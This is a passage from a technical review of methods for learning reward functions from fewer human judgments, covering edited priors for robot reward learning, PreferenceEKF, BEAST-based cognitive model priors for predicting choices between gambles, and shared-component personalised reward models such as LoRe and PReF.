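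Merker and colleagues scored each method by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that ranked highest under its learned reward, scaled by the range of true rewards in the test set. The standard method kept the unedited belief and chose questions with the same information formula. The edited prior outperformed it by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over all 20 cases. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the utensil task, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at the person. This is the maximum of many comparisons, each averaged over only five runs, so it is probably partly luck. These are gains in reward at equal numbers of questions, and they don't report how many questions the edited prior saved.

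Other variants help show where the gain came from. Editing only the irrelevant features was better than the standard method but worse than the full edit, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing misleading information about the neglected features. Replacing the original belief with an unedited Gaussian was worse than the standard method, so the gain did not come from the Gaussian itself. The robot also learned more slowly than with the edited prior when it kept the original belief but chose the questions that would reveal most about the neglected features. Asking about the right features was therefore not enough when the belief about them started out wrong.

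No variant discarded the demonstrations altogether, so the experiment shows the value of removing the bad part of the prior more clearly than the value of keeping the good part. The simulated users also fitted the method's assumptions well, because they attended to each feature either reliably or not at all.

Merker and colleagues then ran some of the learned rewards on a physical arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat in it. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the knife still passed much closer to it after ten questions with the standard method than with the edited prior. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, even random questions worked about as well, because the available trajectories varied so much in direction that many pairs were informative about it.

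### When the diagnosis is wrong

In the simulations, the system had to work out which features the demonstrations had neglected, and sometimes got this wrong. In the coffee case where the user had neglected only the height above the table, for example, it wrongly classified at least one well-taught feature as neglected. The edit then discarded good information, so the robot started with a lower score than a correct diagnosis would have given it. This kind of mistake requires extra questions, but it tends to correct itself, because a flat belief about a feature leads the robot to ask about it.

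The opposite mistake, assuming the user doesn't care about something they do care about, is harder to correct. Suppose the user gives the apple a weight of 0.5. In the edited belief in the table, that value is almost five standard deviations from the centre. The robot also expects to learn little from questions about the apple, so it will rarely ask one. The prenatal testing system had the same weakness. With the robot, the user's answers can still slowly correct the weight if the trajectories happen to differ in their distance from the apple.

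The variation test could also misclassify a neglected feature as a well-taught one. If the other person stood in the far corner during every demonstration, the distances might all be similar even though no one had paid attention to them. The robot would then keep a confident belief that came from the layout of the room. Merker and colleagues suggest updating the diagnosis as answers arrive, but they haven't tested this.

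### Telling people what to look at

The second part of the method is an explanation before the questions, in which the robot names the neglected feature and asks the user to focus on it when comparing trajectories. People seem to need this help. *FARPLS* (2024), a study of people comparing videos of robot movements, found that participants had trouble settling on criteria and noticing details. One of Bıyık and colleagues' participants found it "tricky" to work out what the questions were asking.

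An explanation also changes how the system interprets the answers. The system assumes that the user judges only by the named feature, and sets β to zero for all the others. If that feature is distance from the person, a choice between two equally distant trajectories carries no information, even if one spills the coffee.

In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped at first but later hindered learning. The reward peaked after a few questions and then fell. With two neglected features, explanations made little difference.

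The decline happens because the answers show that the user wants more distance from the person, but not how much that matters compared with the laptop. As consistent answers accumulate, larger weights on the person fit them better. But the length of the weight vector can't exceed 1, so the other weights must shrink. If the person's weight reaches 0.9, the laptop's can be at most 0.44, even if the demonstrations had correctly put it at 0.6.

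Adding explanations to the standard method eventually made it worse in both tasks, whether the demonstrations had neglected one feature or two. The standard method starts with misleading weights on irrelevant features, and answers about the named feature can't directly correct them. For the same reason, an explanation would stop a user who cares about the apple from gradually correcting the edited prior. Merker and colleagues propose naming more features as the robot resolves the first ones, which might prevent the decline.

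People can also interpret the same explanation differently. In the earlier paper, 12 people guided a physical arm after hearing that the robot was uncertain about a feature. Some took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. In the task about distance to a person, the standard deviation between participants was 0.099 with an explanation and 0.022 without any guidance.

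Much of the measured benefit in that study came from how the system weighted the data. Demonstrations that people gave after an explanation raised the normalised reward by 0.021 when the system gave extra weight to the named feature, but lowered it by 0.017 when the system weighted all features equally. When the researchers also applied the extra weighting to demonstrations given without an explanation, the differences between the groups were no longer significant.

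More generally, people's answers depend on how the system asks for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's comparisons fit the choice model that the algorithm assumes, without changing what they want. Training people to use that model worked well, and so did showing them the quantities it relies on, but the second method requires already knowing the reward. Rewording the question had a significant effect only in some cases. When people applied their training to a new task, their answers no longer fitted the model, possibly because they were tired.

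The robot could also ask the user which features matter. For a simulated car, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) combined questions about features with ordinary comparisons and recovered the correct reward faster than with comparisons alone. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) also uses what people choose to mention as evidence of what they care about. Such questions take some of the user's time, but they would give someone who cares about the apple a chance to say so. They work only when people can understand the features.

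### Twelve people and two starting points

Merker and colleagues then tested the edited prior and the explanations with 12 people on the coffee task. Each person tried both the original and the edited prior, with and without an explanation. In each of these four conditions, they answered ten questions for a robot whose demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten for one whose demonstrations had neglected the person.

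The edited prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, by about the same amount. Together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

However, the researchers gave the robot the true list of neglected and irrelevant features, so a wrong diagnosis could not affect the results. The participants gave no demonstrations. A simulated user had produced one flawed set for each of the two tasks, and every participant started from those sets. Participants answered according to four goals that the researchers gave them, such as keeping the mug upright, and the score measured how well the robot learned those goals. The study therefore shows that people can answer these questions well enough for the method to work when the diagnosis is right, but not how often it is right for real teachers.

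The average gain from using both parts was 5.84 times its standard deviation across participants. The gain was therefore very consistent, but not necessarily large, and some consistency is expected when everyone has the same goals and starting point. The study also does not separate the effect of the explanation on people from the effect of the different formula that comes with it, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the earlier paper.

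Explanations improved results with the original prior in this study but eventually worsened them in the simulations. One plausible reason is that the simulated users could weigh all the features at once, which real people find hard. The study also stopped at ten questions, which may have been too early for a decline to appear.

Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload participants reported from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. The edited prior had no effect on workload. Participants did not significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and one said they "liked balancing" the features themselves.

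Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering questions with that of the people who had guided the physical arm in the earlier study. Physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload differed by 6.8 points, which was not significant, and the difference shrank to 2.6 when they left out physical demand. Questions clearly save physical effort, but this comparison gives little evidence that they save mental effort.

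### Better uncertainty estimates without assumptions about preferences

A system can also learn more from each answer by keeping better track of its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this for neural-network reward models. Such a network has thousands of weights, and tracking the uncertainty in all of them, and how those uncertainties are related, takes a lot of computation. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in which the weights can move together. It usually finds these directions by briefly training the network on eight comparisons.

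PreferenceEKF starts with a Gaussian centred on zero and equally wide in every direction. After each answer, it updates the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool in robotics:

new centre = old centre + gain × (actual answer − predicted answer)

The gain is larger when the belief is more uncertain and when the answer depends more strongly on the weights. The Gaussian then narrows in the directions the answer was informative about. This prior includes nothing about what people tend to want.

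Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 further comparisons each. It learned to predict held-out answers faster than three of four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and about as fast as the fourth. That fourth method took 13 hours to run, while PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes. However, choosing questions by expected information was not significantly better than choosing them at random, so the gain seems to have come mainly from learning more from each answer rather than from asking better questions.

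Better predictions of answers also didn't lead to better behaviour, since policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the rewards. In the main tests, a program generated the labels, with some deliberate mistakes. When a crowd of people gave the labels instead, none of the methods predicted their answers well. Zhou and Biyik think this is because people wanted different things, which a single Gaussian can't represent.

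PreferenceEKF's belief is also a Gaussian, but Merker and colleagues' edits wouldn't apply to it directly. Their method depends on each weight representing something a person or a language model can judge, such as the distance to a laptop. A direction in a neural network's weights usually has no such meaning, so there would be no obvious way to decide which directions to keep, flatten or hold near zero.

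## Using psychological theory to predict choices between gambles

A developer can build a theory's assumptions about people into a neural network if the theory makes numerical predictions. The developer generates many of these predictions, trains the network on them, and then trains it on real people's behaviour. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) did this for choices between gambles and called the result a cognitive model prior.

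They varied the amount of real data from about 100 decision problems to more than 10,000, which shows unusually clearly how a prior's influence shrinks as data grows. However, everyone in these experiments plays for money, and the network predicts what share of them will pick each gamble rather than learning what anyone wants. The theory therefore supplies a choice model rather than a prior over reward functions.

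### How BEAST predicts a choice

*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, reproduces one of the questions that participants saw. Machine A pays $26 with 95% probability and otherwise loses $1. Machine B pays $21 with 95% probability and otherwise pays $23. A is worth $24.65 on average and B $21.10, but B can't lose money.

Bourgin and colleagues took their predictions from BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a theory of risky choice by the psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues. According to BEAST, a person picks A if

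(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, ST is the average of a few outcomes the person imagines, and e is random noise. In the example, the first difference favours A by 3.55. The second depends on how the person imagines the outcomes, and BEAST allows four ways:

| Sampling tool | What the person imagines | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
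| Unbiased | An outcome drawn with its real probability | Usually $26 | Usually $21 |
| Equal weighting | An outcome drawn as if all were equally likely | $12.50 on average | $22 on average |
| Sign | Only whether the machine pays or costs money | A gain 95% of the time | Always a gain |
| Pessimism | The worst outcome | −$1 | $21 |

Someone who imagines only the worst outcomes gets 3.55 − 22 = −18.45 and almost certainly picks B. Someone who imagines one unbiased outcome usually gets 3.55 + 5 = 8.55 and will probably pick A.

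To predict how a population will choose, a program simulates thousands of people and counts how many pick each gamble. The simulated people differ in their noise, in how many outcomes they imagine and in which tools they favour. In the version that *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes, each person imagines between one and three outcomes, and the noise has a standard deviation of up to 7. Prospect theory, the best-known account of risky choice, instead assumes that people distort probabilities and payoffs.

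### Training on the theory, then on people

Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 random pairs of gambles and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each gamble in a pair. They trained a network to reproduce these predictions from a plain description of the gambles, then fine-tuned it on real choices. For fine-tuning, they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, from 0.001 to 0.000001. These small steps make the network's starting point act as a prior, as in MandRIL.

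They first tested this on data from two prediction competitions, held in 2015 and 2018, for which students in Israeli laboratories had chosen between gambles. The table gives the mean squared error between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble.

| Model | 2015 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network, no theory | 0.0739 | not given |
| Best standard method, no theory | 0.0552 | not given |
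| BEAST alone | 0.0099 | 0.0070 |
| Competition winner | 0.0088 | 0.0057 |
| Network with cognitive model prior | 0.0053 | 0.0048 |

On the 2015 data, the ordinary network was typically off by about 27 percentage points and the network with the prior by about 7. The improvement over the theory itself was much smaller, from about 10 points to 7.

Bourgin and colleagues built the network with the prior after the competitions had ended and their test data were public, so it never competed, though an earlier model by the same five researchers won in 2018. They tried about 20,000 combinations of settings in choosing the network's design. The competition datasets were also small. When the researchers drew repeated samples of 210 problems from a larger dataset, BEAST's measured error varied a great deal from sample to sample. In *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, Srivastava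 and Sifar (2022) warn more generally against choosing between theories based on very small differences in predictive error.

### A prior that fades

Bourgin and colleagues therefore collected choices13k, a dataset of 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. About 16 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, answered each problem. The researchers set aside a fifth of the problems for testing. They then trained the same network on different shares of the rest, starting either from random weights or from the prior, and repeated this ten times.

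| Share of training data | Approximate number of problems | Error with prior | Error without prior | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 0.016 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| 4% | 416 | 0.0138 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 25% | 2,600 | not given | not given | 0.0009 |
| 50% | 5,200 | not given | not given | 0.0003 |
| 75% | 7,800 | not given | not given | 0.0002 |
| 100% | 10,400 | 0.00945 | 0.00947 | 0.00002 |

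With small training sets, the curve also shows roughly how much the prior reduced the data needed. Training on 104 problems with the prior gave a lower error than training on 416 without it, a reduction of more than 300 problems, or nearly 6,000 judgments at the dataset's average number per problem. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, measured the error of BEAST alone on choices13k at about 0.025. A network with no theory had a higher error than that after 104 problems and a lower one after 416, so the theory alone was about as accurate as a network trained on somewhere between 104 and 416 problems.

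Up to a quarter of the data, the prior's advantage shrank roughly in proportion to the number of problems. With all the data, the typical error was 9.72 percentage points with the prior and 9.73 without it. Some of that error is sampling noise that no model can remove. If 70% of all people would choose a gamble, the share among 16 of them could easily be 11 points higher or lower, though the difference would be smaller if each person's answers vary over repeated trials. As both networks approached this limit, the prior had less error left to reduce. It still shortened training, which saves computing time but doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed.

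The test favoured the theory in one respect. The choices13k problems came from the same 100,000 synthetic problems that Bourgin and colleagues used for pretraining. The network may therefore have been trained on BEAST's predictions for the gambles in the test, although it had not been trained on people's answers to them.

### What the choices leave out

The researchers fixed the reward in advance rather than inferring it from people's choices. They told participants to earn as many dollars as possible and paid them a bonus of 10% of their winnings from one gamble. The only question left was how people choose when they want money.

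The network also predicts only an average. If 60% of choices go to machine A, perhaps 60% of people always prefer it, or everyone picks it 60% of the time. An assistant choosing for one person would need to know which is true. The 2018 competition had a second track for predicting particular individuals, but BEAST has one set of parameters for the whole population.

A model that predicts choices accurately also predicts people's mistakes. Suppose most people choose machine B because the possibility of losing a dollar catches their attention. The network will correctly predict B, but they might not want an assistant to choose B for them. A good choice model could help a system separate people's preferences from such habits, but someone would have to combine it with a method for inferring rewards, which Bourgin and colleagues did not attempt.

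### Students and online workers

The learning curve measures how well a network predicts the people who supplied the data. Thomas and colleagues checked whether the same networks also predict other people, by training on laboratory students and testing on online workers, and the reverse. They rebuilt Bourgin and colleagues' network for this, with these errors on test problems:

| Model | Students (2015 data) | Online workers (choices13k) |
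|---|---|---|
| BEAST alone | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| BEAST, then students' choices | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| The same, with added decision noise | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |
| BEAST, then online workers' choices | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| Online workers' choices only | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |

Fine-tuning on thousands of problems answered by online workers made the predictions for students worse than those of the theory alone. The students and online workers differed most on problems with an obvious answer. In one of Thomas and colleagues' examples, the first gamble pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and the second pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. The first gamble is at least as likely as the second to pay any given amount or more, so there is no reason to choose the second if money is all that matters. On 95% of such problems, students chose the better gamble between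 84% and 100% of the time, and online workers chose it between 62% and 97% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues reproduced much of this difference by assuming that 27.6% of the online workers guessed and that the rest chose like the students, but less decisively. To model the less decisive choices, they multiplied the log-odds of the students' choices by 0.62. If 95% of students would choose a gamble, the adjusted model predicts that 86% of the workers who don't guess would choose it, and 76% of all the workers. With both adjustments, the network trained on students closed more than half of the gap in predicting online workers' choices. That doesn't prove that 27.6% of the workers were guessing, and Thomas and colleagues note that laboratory participants often fail attention checks too.

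The prior still improved predictions of students' choices after the network was trained on all the online data, reducing the error from 0.0194 to 0.0138. With a second network design, the improvement was smaller, from 0.0201 to 0.0183. The prior helped partly because Erev and colleagues had tuned BEAST to students' choices in the 2015 competition, so it already contained some information about students. It therefore depended on data that other researchers had already collected, with 750 choices from each student.

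In the data from online workers, the prior's advantage disappeared for the second network when it was trained on the full dataset, as it had for Bourgin and colleagues, but it remained for the first network. Without the prior, the first network also fitted its training data less well, so it may have needed longer training rather than more choices.

### Theory as a permanent input

A developer can also give the theory's predictions to a machine learning model as an extra input. The winning model in the 2018 competition worked this way, according to *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019). It received the description of the gambles in each problem, BEAST's prediction, and 13 features based on the theory's components.

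Each entry's score is the number of people a researcher would have to observe on a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does. The winner scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, and the only entry without any behavioural theory came 16th of 20 with 15.2. The theory therefore seems to have replaced observations of eight or nine people per problem, though the score of the one theory-free entry also reflects its team's skill.

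The quality of the theory mattered a lot. On problems without feedback, which prospect theory was designed for, BEAST scored 15.2 by itself and 16.8 as an input to a standard learning method. The better of two versions of prospect theory scored 7.2 and 7.6, respectively. Which theory predicts better also depends on how the problems are selected. Agassi and Plonsky (2024) found in *Beyond analytic bounds* that prospect theory excels on problems that researchers construct by hand, while BEAST matches or beats it on randomly selected ones.

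In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of the 2019 paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning model, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted behaviour in new experimental settings better than using people's choices from other settings as the prediction. They conclude that theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory alone predicts badly.

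This differs from Bourgin and colleagues' result with the most training data, where the prior made no difference. One likely reason is that a cognitive model prior only sets the network's starting weights, which enough training overwrites. BEAST-GB receives a prediction from BEAST for every new gamble, so it can still use the theory however much data there is. Bourgin and colleagues suggested making their prior last longer by penalising the network for moving away from its starting weights, or by continuing to train it on BEAST's predictions alongside the real choices.

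In *BEAST-Net*, Shoshan, Hazan and Plonsky made BEAST itself easier to fit to data by rewriting it as a function whose parameters a network can learn. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) presents another hybrid, which predicts about as well as deep networks on the largest public dataset, and its predictions can still be explained in psychological terms.

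### Whether large models replace the theory

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) gave Centaur a prior from earlier research by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model, on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, in tasks that range from gambles to moral dilemmas. In the version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2025, Centaur predicted behaviour well across several kinds of new task, while smaller models and models without the fine-tuning did so only sometimes.

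Using Centaur to predict behaviour in a new experiment is like using the pretrained reward models for Hejna and Sadigh's robots. Earlier participants supplied feedback, so the new experiment may need less. Centaur is also susceptible to the problem that Thomas and colleagues found, because a model trained on recorded choices learns the participants' habits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether predicting people's choices this well is evidence that a model works like a human mind.

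For small networks, a good theory still greatly reduces the data needed. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used the same two steps as Bourgin and colleagues on four tasks in which people learn concepts from examples. In one task, people see a few numbers from a hidden rule and judge which other numbers fit it. The theory is a Bayesian model with 5,084 possible rules, and the training data included people's answers for 178 sets of numbers. On new sets, the correlation with people's answers was 0.54 for a network trained only on people's answers, 0.66 for the theory, and 0.81 for a network trained on both.

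Fine-tuning on human data corrected the theory in recognisable ways. After seeing 66 and 78, the Bayesian model favours "multiples of 6", but people mostly miss that rule and think of even numbers. The fine-tuned network learned to favour even numbers too. In another task, a network that started from theory and was fine-tuned on one laboratory's participants predicted the responses of participants in a later study nearly as well as a network fine-tuned on that study.

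Lake and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so these results don't show that theory would add anything to a model like Centaur. Language models are also already trained on a great deal of psychology. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model trained to reason about the choices in choices13k. In 41 problems, its reasoning mentioned "equiprobability bias", which is close to BEAST's equal-weighting tool. The model may have learned this from the choices or from its pretraining text. If it came from the text, some of the theory is already in the model's prior.

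A theory can also be hard to apply outside the kind of problem it was built for. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studied gambles described in words, such as an option with steady but unexciting rewards, and tried pretraining language models on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST. Models without behavioural theory predicted people's choices between the verbal gambles better than models built around it. BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, which verbal descriptions leave out.

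The most direct test would be to train Centaur on a new task, with and without BEAST's predictions as an input, and compare learning curves like those of Bourgin and colleagues. If the two curves coincided even at 100 problems, starting from Centaur would make BEAST unnecessary for reducing the data needed on that task.

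## Reward models built from shared components

A designer can also assume that everyone's reward function is a mixture of the same few components, in different proportions. This is an assumption about how people differ from one another, whereas BEAST is a theory of how people choose. For a chatbot, one component might reward brevity and another formality. A user's reward is still a weighted sum, but of components that all users share. Once the system has the components, it only has to learn a new user's weights. Tran and colleagues made a similar assumption about their simulated drivers and viewers.

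Sharing components reduces the number of unknowns. If a reward model represents each answer by 4,096 numbers, as in two of the studies below, a separate weighted sum for each user has 4,096 unknown weights. With ten shared components, a new user adds only ten. For 1,000 users, the total falls from about 4.1 million to 51,000, of which 40,960 describe the components and 10,000 describe the users. Researchers call such models low-rank or factorised, because the table of all users' weights is the product of two much smaller tables. The reward can depend on all 4,096 numbers, unlike in a sparse model, but only through ten weighted sums that all users share.

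### Learning the components from other users

Three research teams proposed this kind of reward model for language models at about the same time. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, presented the simplest version, which works as follows:

1. A pretrained reward model turns every answer into 4,096 numbers. This part of the system never changes.
2. Many users compare pairs of answers, and the dataset records who made each comparison.
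3. The system fits the components and all the users' weights together, looking for the values that make the comparisons most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. Each component is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. Each user's weights must be at least zero and add up to 1.
4. For a new user, the system keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights to that person's comparisons.

The last step is an easy calculation with a single best solution. The third step is harder because it multiplies two sets of unknowns, so training can settle on a poor solution. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that their version, PReF, gave erratic results from random starting values. They instead put the answers in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair. They then used singular value decomposition to find the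 few patterns that best reproduce the table, and started training from those.

This works best when many people have judged the same pairs, which is rare in existing datasets, so Shenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate most of their users. PReF also selects which pairs to show each user, choosing those whose outcome is most uncertain given what it has learned about the user's weights.

### How many answers a new user has to give

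*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest learning curve. Its simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Without access to these properties, the system learned 32 components of its own from 60 simulated raters and then adapted to 500 new users. A single reward model for everyone predicted the new users' choices correctly 62.6% of the time.

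| Answers from each new user | Accuracy with personal weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

When a user gave five answers or fewer, the common reward model, which needs no answers from the user, did better than the model fitted to that user. With ten answers the fitted model did better, and most of its improvement came within the first 30.

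Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF with a separate reward model for each simulated user. The separate model needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy, and PReF matched it with about 25 times fewer. Some of this reduction comes from choosing better questions. In another of their tests, PReF needed 15 answers to chosen questions or over 40 answers to random ones to perform equally well, a factor of 2.7. If that ratio also holds here, the shared components reduce the number of comparisons by a factor of about nine.

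A separate model for every user is also a weak baseline, since few developers would build one. PReF did better than a single reward model for all users after five answers from each user. This improves accuracy but requires some feedback from the user, so it saves labels only if the developer had already decided to personalise.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 real volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer gave 15 answers, then chose between GPT-4o's ordinary reply and a version revised to suit them. They preferred the revised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The components came entirely from simulated users, so this is encouraging evidence that such components can transfer to people. However, no volunteer saw a revision meant for someone else, so some of the 67% may reflect a general preference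 for revised replies. Because every volunteer gave 15 answers, the study also doesn't show how many were needed.

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a common reward model trained on the earlier users. Their published accuracies for new users were:

| New users | Answers from each | Common reward model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| 20 people judging summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
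| 643 participants in PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

The simulated users, from the PersonalLLM dataset, were an easy test. Each user is a combination of existing reward models, as *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) also describes, so LoRe's assumption holds by construction. The comparisons were easy too, because each was between a user's favourite and least favourite of eight answers.

For the summaries, LoRe was more accurate for new workers than the common model by 6.2 points when each earlier worker had given 100 answers. This advantage fell to 2.4 points when each had given 150, mainly because the common model had improved.

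On PRISM, four real answers raised accuracy by ten points. This would be the most impressive result, but it is doubtful. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) report that a bug in the data preparation code affected LoRe's published accuracies, according to their correspondence with Bose and colleagues.

### A retest on real people's choices

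Eldagla and colleagues refitted LoRe with corrected data, along with a method of their own. Their method splits each user's weights into a population average and a personal deviation from it. Setting all the deviations to zero after training gives everyone the same reward function, so the change in accuracy measures the value of personalisation.

Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points for 200 people from Community Alignment, who had typically made 225 comparisons each. Results were no better for the people with the most data. Eldagla and colleagues also kept the components fixed and learned personal weights for 60 new users from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons. The personal weights never did better than the population average, and with five comparisons they were 1.2 points worse.

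The population average still predicted the new users' choices 2.9 points more accurately than the pretrained reward model did, without using any of their answers. LoRe did worse than the pretrained model on Community Alignment because it memorised its training data, predicting 99.5% of the training comparisons correctly but only 61% of new ones.

The method can detect personal differences when they are large. Eldagla and colleagues created simulated users who often wanted opposite things. A single reward function predicted 52% of these users' choices, while personal ones predicted 91%. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The PRISM participants' real preferences may differ too little for the method to detect, or in ways that these components can't capture.

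One possible reason is that the 4,096 numbers came from a reward model trained without regard to individual users, which may weaken its response to qualities that people disagree about, as in the earlier example of the cup. Barreto and colleagues found something similar with simulated users. When they refitted only the last layer of the common reward model to ten answers from each new user, accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 62.9%. Components learned from the same data, but with each rater identified, reached 70.5%. Part of the difference may be because the refitted layer had 1,024 weights to fit per user, compared with 32 for the components.

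Other recent work is more favourable to personal weights. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, object that existing methods estimate each new user's weights in isolation, ignoring what is known about how weights vary between people. Their system represents each user by a bell curve, which is wider if the user's answers are few or inconsistent, and sets the user's weights by comparing that curve with one for each component. It also trains the whole language model instead of relying on fixed numbers. It outperformed both LoRe and a common reward model on three datasets, including PRISM and the Reddit summaries.

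*One Adapts to Any* (2026) addresses the same problem by learning starting weights from earlier users, much as MandRIL does for whole networks. In principle, either approach should reduce the harm from personalising after only a few answers, by the same kind of shrinkage used in conjoint analysis.

### Components with names

A developer can also choose the components in advance. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and readability. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 10 on each quality. Go and colleagues added the answer's length as a fourteenth component and fitted a weight for each component to people's comparisons. These weights describe people in general, so any reduction in feedback is in the labels needed to train a common reward model.

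To see how much data the weights require, the researchers trained pairs of reward models on separate samples of 100 to 10,000 comparisons. They then checked whether both models gave similar scores to the answers that one of them ranked highest. The 14-weight models agreed closely once each had more than about 500 comparisons. Ordinary reward models agreed much less, especially with small samples. However, two models can agree and both be wrong. For example, two models that simply preferred longer answers would agree after very few comparisons.

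Another of their tests better shows what the components can replace. Each reward model picked the answer it scored highest out of 16, and the language model Claude 2 compared that answer with a random one from the same 16.

| Reward model | Human comparisons used | Share of contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, based on Flan-T5 | 10,000 | 59% |
| Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone | None needed | 71% |
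| 14 weights, scores from Flan-T5 | 10,000 | 74% |
| 14 weights, scores from GPT-3.5 | 10,000 | 81% |
| Ordinary, trained on a larger collection | More than 10,000 | 83% |

A single score needs no human comparisons, because its weight doesn't affect which answer ranks first. It still did better than an ordinary reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons. Fitting the other 13 weights added about 3 points, which is within the margin of error. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the language model had already learned about helpful answers, and little from learning how much people care about each quality. The judge was also a language model, so it may simply favor the same kinds of answers as the scorer. Go and colleagues did not test these choices on people.

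The fitted weights are also a poor guide to what people value. Readability had a weight of +0.18 with scores from GPT-3.5 but −0.12 with scores from Flan-T5, even though the human comparisons were the same. This is probably because many of the qualities overlap.

Rubric reward models grade an answer against a written list of criteria. They have the same form if they combine the grades in a weighted sum. When the developer sets the weights by hand, the model needs no comparisons, but nothing tests whether the weights match what people want.

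Named components can also fail because people don't always judge things by their parts. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate opinion about bounciness, colour or size. Asking about those features would waste that person's time.

### Preferences that no mixture can express

A fixed set of components, like any fixed set of features, can't represent some reward functions, however much feedback is collected. The mixtures it can represent are called the span of the components.

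Suppose the components cover length and formality, but a user cares mostly about humour. Let the user's reward be 0.6 times something the components can express plus 0.8 times humour, where the two vary independently and by the same amount. The best mixture of components has a correlation of 0.6 with the user's true reward. If both are normally distributed, this mixture predicts the user's preference in only 70% of pairs. More feedback will bring the system closer to this mixture but can't raise its accuracy above 70%.

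A user who chooses carelessly can be just as hard to predict as one who wants humour, so the system may also misidentify the problem. Repeating some questions can help distinguish the two, because a user who wants humour will usually give the same answer again and a careless user often won't.

Some volunteers who tried PReF preferred the personalised reply almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that PReF's small set of attributes may have included nothing that mattered to the indifferent volunteers.

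LoRe can't represent every linear combination of its components, because its weights can't be negative. With one component, it gives everyone the same reward function, so it can't represent two people who want opposite things. On Eldagla and colleagues' simulated users, LoRe with one component scored 51%, about the same as guessing, while their own method, which allows negative weights, scored 89% with one. LoRe needed a second component, pointing in the opposite direction, to match that score.

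More components let the system represent more people, but they also require more answers from each. The single-weight example from earlier can be extended to show the trade-off. Suppose the error in each weight is 1/n after n answers, and leaving out a component adds the square of its weight. If a user's squared weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the total error with K components is

error = K/n + (½)ᴷ

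| Components | Error after 10 answers | Error after 40 answers | Error after 500 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
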